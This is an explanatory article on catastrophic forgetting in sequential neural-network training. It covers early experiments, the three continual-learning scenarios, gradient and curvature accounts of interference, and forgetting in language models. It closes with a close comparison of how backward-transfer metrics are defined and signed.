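# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential training, and whether a network's architecture can prevent it

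## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what would it mean to prevent it by architecture?

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose much of what it learned from earlier data when it trains on new data. It appears in sequential training, where a model learns a series of tasks one after another and each data set is available only during its own phase. It is the central problem of continual learning, the part of machine learning that deals with models that keep learning over time. The usual way around it is costly. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new.

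A small 2013 experiment by Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, reported in *Compete to Compute*, shows the effect. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 until it misclassified only 1.38% of test images, then trained it on the digits 5 to 9. When they tested it on 0 to 4 again, the error had risen to 57.84%. Guessing among five digits would give an error of 80%, so the network had retained some of what it learned, but little of practical use.

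They ran the same test on two other networks. One used rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input) instead of the older sigmoid units, and its error on the first group ended at 16.63%. In the other, units competed in pairs and only the stronger of each pair passed on a signal, and its error ended at 6.12%. These figures are averages over ten runs that varied widely, and they changed with the training settings. Nothing in the training procedure protected the old digits in any of the three networks. The difference came from how the networks were built, which is why people have hoped that the right structure might prevent forgetting altogether.

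The experiment was easier for the networks than it looks. Before the second phase, the researchers saved the output layer, the last set of weights, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice among five digits. They restored it before retesting, which in effect limited the network's choices to the group each test image came from. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching* (2017) describes a version without this help, in which a single output layer has to choose among all ten digits. Ordinary training then reached 47.72% accuracy overall, roughly the score of a network that gets the new five digits right and the old five always wrong. Forgetting can also be very fast. In *Deep Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2019), one pass over the second group of digits cut accuracy on the first group to 10%, while accuracy on the new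 digits was above 97%.

### Training, and where the problem came from

A network computes its output by means of weights, adjustable numbers on the connections between its units. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats:

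$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. In sequential training, L is computed only on the current task's data, so the formula has no term for damage to an earlier task.

Researchers knew early on that training a network on a new task would do some damage to what it had already learned. Hinton and co-workers suggested in 1986 that the damage might be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones (reviewed in van de Ven et al., 2024). Three years later, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found severe forgetting in a network they had taught the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, then the 17 that involve adding two (described in French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*). Within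 one to five rounds of training on the twos, correct answers on the ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right.

They chose the word "catastrophic" for the contrast with people. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The subjects also forgot the old pairs, but gradually. Roger Ratcliff reported in 1990 that networks of several types and sizes also lost well-learned material abruptly.

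In this early work, Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks often relearned their old material very quickly, so a score of zero did not always mean that a network had lost everything. Later work found cases where more had been lost. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff suspected that forgetting was caused by the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise to new inputs. French therefore listed, among the questions their papers had raised, whether anyone could design a distributed architecture that avoids the problem. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

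A solution has to balance stability, which is keeping what was learned, with plasticity, which is the ability to learn something new. Stability alone is trivial to achieve by freezing every weight, but the network then can't learn anything. An average score can hide which of the two a method lacks, because a network that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as one with the scores reversed.

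### Three settings and three benchmarks

The 2013 and 2017 digit experiments used nearly the same data and differed mainly in what the network received at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) showed how much this difference matters in *Three scenarios for continual learning* and gave the variants names that are still used. The variants differ in whether the network receives a task identifier (a label for the task an input belongs to) at test time.

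In task-incremental learning, the model is given the identity of the task, much as someone who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which instrument they are playing. In domain-incremental learning, the model isn't given the task's identity, but the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, as when a driver who learned in sunshine has to drive in snow. In class-incremental learning, the task's identity is also missing, and each task brings new classes. A model trained on cats and dogs, then on cows and horses, must also tell a cat from a cow, although the two never appeared in the same training phase.

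Any sequence of tasks can take all three forms. The standard illustration is Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Under the task-incremental rules, the model might be told that an image shows either a 0 or a 1 and have to say which. Under the domain-incremental rules, it must say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which means even or odd if the digits are paired in their usual order. Under the class-incremental rules, it must name the digit.

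Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but scrambles the pixels, with a different fixed scrambling for each task. Split CIFAR-100, which is harder, divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks of ten classes. The table gives average test accuracy over all tasks after plain sequential training and after joint training on all tasks at once. The Permuted MNIST figures come from van de Ven and Tolias, and the others from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022).

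| Benchmark | Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | sequential | 84.32% | 60.13% | 19.89% |
| Split MNIST | joint | 99.67% | 98.59% | 98.17% |
| Permuted MNIST | sequential | 81.79% | 78.51% | 17.26% |
| Permuted MNIST | joint | 97.68% | 97.59% | 97.59% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | sequential | 61.43% | 18.42% | 7.71% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | joint | 78.78% | 46.85% | 49.78% |

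The class-incremental score on Split MNIST is almost exactly what a network would get by recognising only the last two digits. The domain-incremental score, 60.13%, is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With task labels, the same training procedure reaches 84.32%, so a claim to have "solved forgetting on Split MNIST" means little unless it specifies the column. For Split CIFAR-100, the researchers trained the networks' image-processing layers on other photographs beforehand and then froze them, so all the forgetting in those rows happened in the few layers that could still change.

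Van de Ven and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers seldom used permuted MNIST any more because they considered it too artificial. Recognising digits under ten fixed scramblings of their pixels has no practical use. The benchmark is common in older papers, including several that introduced the best-known remedies for forgetting.

### The same problem in language models

For language models, the nearest equivalent is continual pre-training. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines it as updating an already trained model with new unlabelled text, often from a different domain, while trying to preserve its general competence. The model is still trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing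 among 20 equally likely tokens.

The main large-scale example below comes from *TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026). TFGN is an addition to the transformer, the standard network design for language models. Ganguli trained models on up to six kinds of text in turn: prose, Python, mathematics, biomedical text, Chinese and JavaScript, with a billion tokens of each. The comparison models showed forgetting at this scale. After its Python phase, an ordinary model with eight billion parameters (weights) was given the opening words of a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence and continued it with Python code. Perplexity rises in such a case, but it is an average over tokens, so it does not show that the model has stopped writing prose.

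Some of Ganguli's comparison models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way of adjusting a large model by training relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes an existing weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with W + BA. The rank, the inner dimension that B and A share, limits how much the adapter can change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 256 has about 2.1 million trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Ganguli's LoRA models forgot heavily even though W was frozen. Every input passes through the sum W + BA, so if successive tasks all train the same adapter, later ones can still spoil the result for earlier ones.

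It is unclear how far findings from small image networks apply to such models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that pre-training reduces forgetting without eliminating it, and warns that conclusions from networks trained from scratch may not generalise. Size alone does not prevent forgetting, however. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, cites work in which forgetting during instruction tuning got worse as models grew from one to seven billion parameters.

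Continual pre-training could count as either domain-incremental or task-incremental. It looks domain-incremental because the vocabulary of possible outputs stays the same and no label comes with the text. But van de Ven and colleagues, in their 2024 review, count a problem as task-incremental if inputs from different tasks are easy to tell apart, as Chinese and JavaScript are. Doing without a task identifier is therefore probably a weaker achievement on Ganguli's six domains than on Split MNIST, where a 3 and an 8 may come from different tasks and look much alike.

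### Four responses, and a checklist for the strong claim

Hou and colleagues sort the classical remedies into four families.

- A penalty term is an addition to the loss that makes it costly to change weights judged important for earlier tasks; elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known case.
- Gradient projection leaves the loss alone and removes from each update the component that would disturb earlier tasks.
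- Episodic memory stores examples from earlier tasks for use in later training, and training on them again is called replay.
- Architectural protection limits forgetting through the network's structure, for instance through which units an input activates or which weights it updates.

The families overlap. Gradient episodic memory, for example, stores old examples to work out which directions to remove. In language models, replay is the method that others need to outperform. *Beyond Static Models* describes it as widely used and often effective, and Hou and colleagues cite a recipe with a small replay buffer that kept forgetting close to negligible in models of up to ten billion parameters.

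The strong architectural claim is that a network's structure can prevent catastrophic forgetting without other aids or, in Ganguli's words, with "no replay, no task IDs, no penalty term". A checklist for judging any method should include these three conditions and two more that papers often leave unstated.

1. **No penalty term.** The loss is the one that ordinary training on the current task would use.
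2. **No stored examples.** Nothing from earlier data sets returns in later phases. A generator that produces imitations of the old data fails this condition too, since it carries the same information in another form.
3. **No task identifier,** in training or in use.
4. **No known task boundaries.** Nobody tells the method when one task's data end and the next begin.
5. **No growth in size.** The model, along with anything saved beside it, stays the same size however many tasks arrive.

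Gradient projection could satisfy the first three conditions, but it does not count as architecture because it changes the update rule. Ganguli rules it out separately.

The fourth condition is easy to miss because "task-agnostic" has several meanings. It can mean that the model has no task label at test time, that it has none in training, that it gets no signal when tasks switch, or that there are no separate tasks at all. A method may need no task label for any single input and still need a signal when tasks switch. For example, EWC, as van de Ven and colleagues ran it in 2022, makes an extra pass over each task's data when that task ends, so it needs to be told when that happens. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) lists learning without task boundaries among the features of an ideal method, together with constant memory and no "oracle" that supplies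 the task at test time.

Constant memory matters because a model that can grow without limit can avoid forgetting trivially, by using a separate network for each task, provided that a label identifies which network to use. Enlarging a model once, before the sequence starts, does not break the fifth condition, but a fair comparison then needs an ordinary model of the same enlarged size. A method that meets all five conditions must still learn new tasks about as well as ordinary training does, because freezing the weights would also prevent forgetting.

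The paired-unit network of 2013, which had 6.12% error, meets two of the five conditions on this checklist because it used no penalty term and no stored examples. It fails the other three. Srivastava and colleagues had to know when the first group of digits ended so they could save its output layer, and which group they were testing so they could restore that layer. Each further task would also have added another output layer to keep.

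## Why does learning a new task damage an old one?

Training on a new task changes the old task's loss because both tasks use the same weights. For a small step, the two tasks' gradients determine how large the change is and whether it helps or hurts. Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains on task B. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two losses at the current weights θ. A step of size η on task B moves the weights by −ηg_B, and A's loss changes by approximately

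$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta \, g_A \cdot g_B$$

The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the two gradients' weight-by-weight products. If it is positive, a training step on B lowers the loss on both tasks. If it is negative, the gradients point against each other, and the step makes performance on A worse.

This first-order account leaves something out. Forgetting begins just after the network has finished learning A, when A's gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage at the point where the damage starts. The next term in the expansion fills the gap:

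$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta \, g_A \cdot g_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \, g_B^\top H_A \, g_B$$

H_A is the Hessian of A's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum, the gradient of A's loss is zero, but a step in any direction still raises the loss unless the loss is flat in that direction. Because of this curvature, training on B can damage A even when the two gradients are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero.

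### An example with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the whole process. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 1. Task B also has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 0.

Both weights start at zero. The two inputs in task A are equal, so the weights have equal gradients and rise together until they sum to 1, at (0.5, 0.5). When training on task B begins, the model's prediction for (1, 0) is w₁, which is 0.5 but should be 0. The second input is 0, so w₂ has zero gradient and stays at 0.5 while w₁ falls to 0. Training ends at (0, 0.5), and the prediction for task A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

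The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks, and training on both examples together would have reached them, so the model had enough capacity. It forgot because B's loss depends only on w₁, so training on B lowered w₁ without raising w₂ to compensate.

Both terms of the expansion contribute to the damage. At (0.5, 0.5), A's gradient is zero and B's is (0.5, 0). Every entry of H_A is 1, so the first step raises A's loss by 0.125η², all of it from the second-order term. After that step, A's gradient is no longer zero and its dot product with B's is negative, so the first-order term also raises A's loss from then on. By the end of B's training, A's loss has risen from 0 to 0.125.

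Reversing the order doesn't help. The initial weights already predict 0 for task B, so training on B doesn't change them, and training on A then moves B's prediction from 0 to 0.5. Alternating between the tasks does help. After successive rounds of A and B, the prediction for A is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the weights approach (0, 1). But sequential training doesn't allow alternation. Later sections work out how elastic weight consolidation and gradient projection each handle this example.

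### Curvature and distance

The same reasoning applies to the whole of B's training. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, assumed that the network had reached a minimum of A's loss and wrote Δw for the total movement of the weights during task B. The rise in A's loss is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H_A \,\Delta w \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$$

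where λ_max is the curvature of A's loss in its steepest direction. Forgetting should therefore be small if the first solution lies in a wide, flat valley or if the second task doesn't move the weights far.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on two tasks from Permuted MNIST, using two training regimes. The "stable" regime had settings that lead to flatter minima, such as dropout (switching off random units during training) and a decaying learning rate, and the "plastic" regime did not. Forgetting was 1.61 on their scale when both tasks used the stable regime, 4.77 when only the first did, 12.45 when only the second did, and 19.37 when neither did. The first task's regime therefore mattered more, but the second's also had an effect.

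Forgetting depends on the second task as well as on the curvature around the first solution. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) held the first task constant and found that forgetting varied considerably with the second. This is consistent with the formula, since the second task determines Δw.

With more than two tasks, the damage a new task does to an old one depends on how the tasks in between moved the weights. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) extends the expansion to a longer sequence and finds an additional term that multiplies the latest movement of the weights by the sum of all earlier movements since the old task. This term increases the old task's loss beyond the sum of each task's separate effect if the latest task moves the weights further in the same direction, but the old task can partly recover if the weights move back.

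This analysis is an approximation that holds near the old solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it can fail badly farther away, though they argue that large networks have well-behaved losses around their minima. Researchers still use it. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026), for example, also treats local forgetting as old-task curvature along the direction of the update.

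### Overlap and task similarity

In the two-weight example, B could damage A because both inputs were non-zero in the first position. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give a general formula for the shift in A's predictions after training on B to convergence with squared error:

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,K_{BB}^{-1}\,r_B$$

Here r_B contains the model's errors on B before it trains on B. K_AB measures the overlap between A's examples and B's, and K_BB measures the overlap among B's examples. In a linear model, the overlap of two examples is the inner product of their inputs. The example above has K_AB = 1, K_BB = 1 and r_B = 0.5, so the formula gives the correct shift of −0.5. If B's input had been (1, −1), K_AB would have been zero and training on B could not have changed A's prediction.

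The formula is exact when only a final linear layer is trainable. In a full network, overlap means the similarity between the gradients of the outputs for two examples, and the formula becomes an approximation. In small networks trained on Split MNIST and a similar split of CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs), the predicted and actual shifts had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Hidekel and Raviv also found that just one to six independent directions of change in the old outputs accounted for 50–90% of the shift, measured by its squared size.

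Learning a new task damages an old one only if the tasks overlap and the model makes errors on the new one, so greater similarity doesn't always cause more damage. Suppose inputs A and B each have length 1 and target 1, and their inner product is c. After a linear model learns A from zero, its prediction for B is c. Correcting the error of 1 − c then changes its prediction for A by c(1 − c). This change is zero when the inputs are unrelated (c = 0) or identical (c = 1), and largest halfway between. If B's target is 0 instead, the prediction for A falls by c², which is largest when the inputs are identical, because the two tasks then require different outputs for the same input.

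Experiments with image networks have also found that forgetting is worst when the two tasks are moderately similar. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) started from two results that seemed to contradict each other. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less if the next task was another pair of objects than if it was a pair of animals. But when the first task contained two animals and two objects, a second task with objects damaged the old object classes more than the animal classes.

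Ramasesh and colleagues argue that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. The first network had never needed to separate animals from objects, so its features were similar for both, and animals were only a somewhat less similar task. The second network had learned to separate them, which left little overlap between a new object task and the old animal classes. The researchers tested this explanation by adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, to encourage the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and found that this reduced forgetting.

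*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reproduced the intermediate peak in two-layer networks. But a 2013 study found that the effect of similarity was inconsistent across activation functions, according to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Theory also suggests there is no simple rule. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) proves for linear models that with two tasks, greater similarity between their ideal weights reduces forgetting. With four tasks, making two of them less similar can reduce it.

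Extra capacity changes how forgetting depends on task similarity but doesn't eliminate forgetting. In the linear model of *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), forgetting rises and then falls as tasks become more similar, but only when the model has far more weights than it needs. Some forgetting remains even in the limit of extreme size, and the amount depends on the tasks.

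### The output layer or the layers beneath it

Training on a new task can damage an old one by changing the output layer, so that the same internal activity produces different outputs, or by changing the activity itself, which researchers call representation drift. Ramasesh and colleagues studied drift by giving each task its own output layer, so that the second task could not overwrite the first one's. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and compared each layer's activity before and after training on the second task. The activity barely changed in layers near the input but changed a great deal in deeper ones. Resetting the deepest layers to their old weights restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of early layers restored much less. The pattern held across three standard network designs.

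Most language models have a single output layer for all kinds of text, which exposes them to damage that this experiment excluded. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced part of this damage to tokens that are missing from the new data. The output layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. At each position in the training text, the gradient raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. If a model trains on Korean, many English tokens are almost never correct, so nearly every update lowers their scores.

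These pushes are tiny and might not matter under plain gradient descent. But language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. As a result, even a small gradient produces a step of nearly full size if it always points the same way.

Han and colleagues measured how much of the forgetting came from this by repeatedly training models on 40 million tokens of Korean text, each time freezing a different group of weights at its original values. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, which make up most of the output layer, removed 31–51% of the forgetting in five models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, without impairing their learning of Korean. (In the model with the highest figure, the same weights also encode the input tokens, so the effects of the two roles can't be separated.) Freezing an equal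 number of weights in the body of the network removed only 0.4–12.3%. These results are stronger evidence than a record of which weights changed most, since a weight can change a lot without causing any harm.

At least half of the forgetting in most of these models still came from somewhere else, and where depended on the data. In three models fine-tuned on English instructions, which bring in little new vocabulary, freezing the output layer removed less than 3% of the forgetting in two and 11.6% in the third. Freezing the feed-forward layers in the body removed 28–45%, but it also prevented some of the new learning.

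Forgetting was also greater when more of the old text's tokens were rare in the new data. About 34% of the tokens in the old text were rare in the new mathematics data, 56% in the code and 63% in the Korean text. Training a model with 410 million parameters on each dataset raised its average loss on old text by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 nats per token, respectively (nats are the units of a loss based on natural logarithms), so perplexity rose by about 4%, 8% and 93%. The learning rates and test texts differed somewhat between these runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the ratios.

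Han and colleagues changed one setting of Adam, for the output layer only, so that very small gradients no longer produced full-sized steps. This prevented 39–68% of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion parameters, on average without harming new learning, though results for the 410-million-parameter model varied widely between runs. Like gradient projection, this method changes the update rule, not the architecture. Editing the output layer after training undid less than 5% of the forgetting. The changes to that layer's weights include both harmful drift and adjustments that partly compensate for it, so an edit aimed at the drift either erases those adjustments or leaves them with nothing to correct.

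A LoRA adapter normally leaves the output layer frozen, which accounts for much of its protection against forgetting. Making the output layer trainable alongside the adapter raised forgetting from 0.12 to 2.82 nats. The adapter's learning rate, ten times the one used for ordinary training, made the damage worse.

Freezing the output layer does not prevent forgetting, however. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, kept it frozen throughout and trained a 48-layer language model on word inflection in seven languages, one after another. With a frozen output layer, all forgetting has to come from drift in the activity that reaches it, and the relation is exact. Let m be the model's margin, the score of the correct token minus the score of some competitor. If e is the drift in the final internal activity, and u_y and u_c are the output rows of the correct token and the competitor,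 then

$$m_{\text{after}} = m_{\text{before}} + (u_y - u_c)\cdot e$$

The competing token scores higher than the correct one when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the original margin. Even a small drift can cause an error if it points directly against u_y − u_c, but drift at right angles to u_y − u_c leaves the margin unchanged, however large it is.

Drift on general text can be a misleading measure of forgetting. Wu compared three ways of storing new knowledge: one LoRA adapter shared by all tasks, a new adapter for each task that was then merged into the model, and a large built-in table whose entries the model looks up by short sequences of tokens. Updating only the table disturbed the model's activity on general mathematics and code the least. Yet the model's average loss on the inflection tasks it had already learned rose by 0.31 nats, about the same as with the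 shared adapter (0.30) and about twice as much as with merged adapters (0.16). Wu attributes this to later tasks overwriting table entries that earlier tasks also used.

Forgetting did track drift on the old tasks' own inputs, measured from when the model had learned each task. Across 18 combinations of task and method, the rank correlation between this drift and the rise in loss was 0.85. The experiment used one task order and one training run per method, but a separate experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model gave a correlation of 0.71. Drift also causes problems for methods that protect particular directions in a network. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2025), in *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings*, found that the directions old tasks depend on move during fine-tuning, so a record of them goes out of date.

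*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports a much larger set of measurements, covering twenty models, but they should not count as evidence. Ten of the models are closed, so outsiders have no access to their weights. According to the paper, the coding accuracy of one of these, Claude Fable 5, fell from 92.4% to 61.2% after training on mathematics and then on medical questions. The paper describes how Lundstrom-Imanov collected the closed models' outputs through the companies' interfaces, from fixed versions where possible, but never explains how anyone fine-tuned them. Querying a fixed version of a model can't make it forget. The results for open models are also inconsistent, since Llama 4 Scout has the same coding score, 35.1%, after two tasks in one table and after three in another. The paper's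 conclusion that the middle layers are damaged most is therefore poorly supported.

### Unequal amounts of data, and practice

Forgetting can happen even when the task does not change at all. Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, analysed a network that learns the same target function from two separate data sets, one after the other. Their theory applies to extremely wide networks that fit each data set perfectly. If the two sets are the same size and free of noise, the second always improves the network. If the second is much smaller, test error rises, an effect they call self-knowledge forgetting. In the limit of a very large first data set,

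$$\frac{\text{error after both data sets}}{\text{error after the first alone}} \approx \frac{1}{1-\gamma_B}$$

where γ_B lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the size of the second data set and on the network. If γ_B were 0.5, for instance, the second round of training would double the error. The network would still be far better than one trained on the small data set alone, but it would have been better to stop after the first.

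The overlap formula suggests why. After training on the large data set, the network is still slightly wrong on some of the new examples, and correcting those errors also changes its predictions for other inputs. A small data set has few examples to limit these side effects. Karakida and Akaho saw the same pattern in ordinary networks. Test error fell steadily when they trained on a series of equal sets of 500 images, but not when they trained on 10,000 images followed by a series of smaller sets from the same collection.

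They also considered targets that differ slightly. Given plenty of data, a network that has learned only A has almost no error on A. After it learns B, its error on A settles at a level proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the similarity of the two targets. Any difference between the targets therefore causes some forgetting, even if ρ is close to 1. This matches the case of identical inputs with different answers. The finding that intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting came from tasks whose inputs also differed, so it is consistent with this result.

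How badly a network forgets an old task also depends on how often it has practised that task. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained a network on ten related questions about images, such as whether a picture contained a red object. Each time they added a question, they kept training on all the earlier ones. The second question severely disrupted the first, but later questions caused less and less disruption. They also copied the network at various stages and trained the copies on the new question alone. The copies still forgot, but more slowly the more often they had practised the old question. An experiment with only two tasks may therefore overstate the forgetting in a longer series, but only if the old data remain available for practice.

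## How is backward transfer measured, and when does it mislead?

Backward transfer (BWT) is the usual summary of forgetting over a whole sequence of tasks. It is the average change in performance on earlier tasks between when the model learned each one and the end of the sequence. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed it because most earlier papers had reported only average performance across tasks.

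### The results matrix

To compute BWT, researchers test the model on every task each time it finishes training on one. The scores form a matrix R, in which R(i,j) is accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks. An untrained network would score 10% on each.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95% | 12% | 11% |
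| After training on task 2 | 80% | 94% | 14% |
| After training on task 3 | 70% | 85% | 93% |

The diagonal holds the score on each task just after the model learned it. Scores on old tasks are below the diagonal, and scores on tasks the model has not yet trained on are above it. For T tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define average accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer as

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

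$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

where b_i is the accuracy of a randomly initialised network on task i. In the example, average accuracy is 82.7%. Task 1 fell by 25 points and task 2 by 9, so BWT is −17 points. Just before training on tasks 2 and 3, the model scored 2 and 4 points better on them than an untrained network, so forward transfer is +3 points.

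The average of the diagonal is called learning accuracy (LA), which *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) uses as a measure of plasticity. It follows from the definitions that

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \mathrm{LA} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\mathrm{BWT}$$

In the example, learning accuracy is 94%, and subtracting two thirds of 17 points gives 82.7%. The identity separates weak learning from forgetting, which average accuracy alone cannot do.

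In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own experiments, a network was trained on 20 tasks of rotated digits in turn. Plain sequential training had a BWT of −8 points with one pass over each task's data and −40 with five. By the identity above, learning accuracy rose from about 61% to 81%, so the network trained for five passes had more accuracy to lose. The small loss after one pass was therefore partly a result of weak learning, although the extra passes did also lower final accuracy from 53% to 43%.

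### The best earlier score, and other variants

BWT uses only the diagonal and the last row, so it misses whatever happened in between. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare the final score with the best earlier one instead:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

In their example, a model scores 70% on a task at first, 80% after the next task, then 60% and finally 50%. BWT counts a loss of 20 points, while the forgetting measure counts 30. In the three-task example, both give a loss of 17 points because no old task ever improved. As *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) points out, the forgetting measure is never smaller than −BWT, since the best earlier score is at least as high as the score just after learning. The forgetting measure is also more sensitive to noise, because the highest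 of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

The inequality is a useful check on published tables. *FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware classifiers, lists one method with a BWT of −0.169 and a forgetting score of 0.096. These numbers are incompatible under the standard definitions, so the study must define at least one of them differently or average over different tasks.

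Robotics researchers often report negative backward transfer (NBT), where a positive value means forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* averages each task's drop over all later stages, then averages across tasks. In the three-task example, task 1 was down 15 points after one further task and 25 after two, an average of 20. Task 2 was down 9, so NBT is 14.5 points. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same name for the average drop at the final stage only, which would be 17 points here.

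Forward transfer has even more versions. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) averages all the scores above the diagonal without subtracting an untrained network's score, which would turn the example's +3 points into 12.3. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much better the model does than a fresh network over the whole course of learning a task. In class-incremental learning, the original version is nearly always close to zero because the network has not formed outputs for classes it has never seen.

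### Signs and units for language models

Accuracy goes up as a model improves, but perplexity and loss go down, so researchers who use them to compute backward transfer (BWT) have to choose whether to reverse its sign. Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026), in *The Art of Not Forgetting*, do not reverse it. They trained small models on 15 kinds of text in turn and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Their BWT is the final value for a kind of text minus the value just after the model learned it, so a positive number means forgetting.

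Ganguli uses the relative change in perplexity and reverses the sign. For a single domain, with P for perplexity,

$$\mathrm{bwt} = -\,\frac{P_{\text{final}} - P_{\text{just learned}}}{P_{\text{just learned}}}$$

Here a negative number means forgetting, and there is no lower limit. If perplexity triples, the result is −2. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) uses the same sign convention but measures the change in log perplexity.

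Suppose that a model's perplexity on old text rises from 20 to 30, and that its tokens are four bytes long on average. The three conventions give different values for this one event:

| Convention | Calculation | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Relative perplexity, sign reversed | −(30 − 20) / 20 | −0.50 |
| Log perplexity, sign reversed | −(ln 30 − ln 20) | −0.41 |
| Bits per byte | log₂(30/20) / 4 | +0.15 |

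A BWT of +0.15 in one paper and −0.50 in another can therefore describe the same amount of forgetting. Converting one to the other requires the text's average token length, and it works only for a single domain, not for an average over several. For example, if perplexity doubles on one domain and halves on another, the average change in log perplexity is zero, but the average relative BWT is −0.25.

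No formula converts any of these values into accuracy. A model's perplexity can rise while its most probable answer stays the same, or rise only modestly while its writing changes completely, as when Ganguli's model continued prose with Python. Atmuri and Bhogarajula also tested their method on Split MNIST and reported a BWT of about −0.021, still in bits per byte. Under their convention, this means that predictions on the old digits improved slightly, whereas the same number in accuracy would mean a loss of about two points. They warn against comparing these values with published accuracies.

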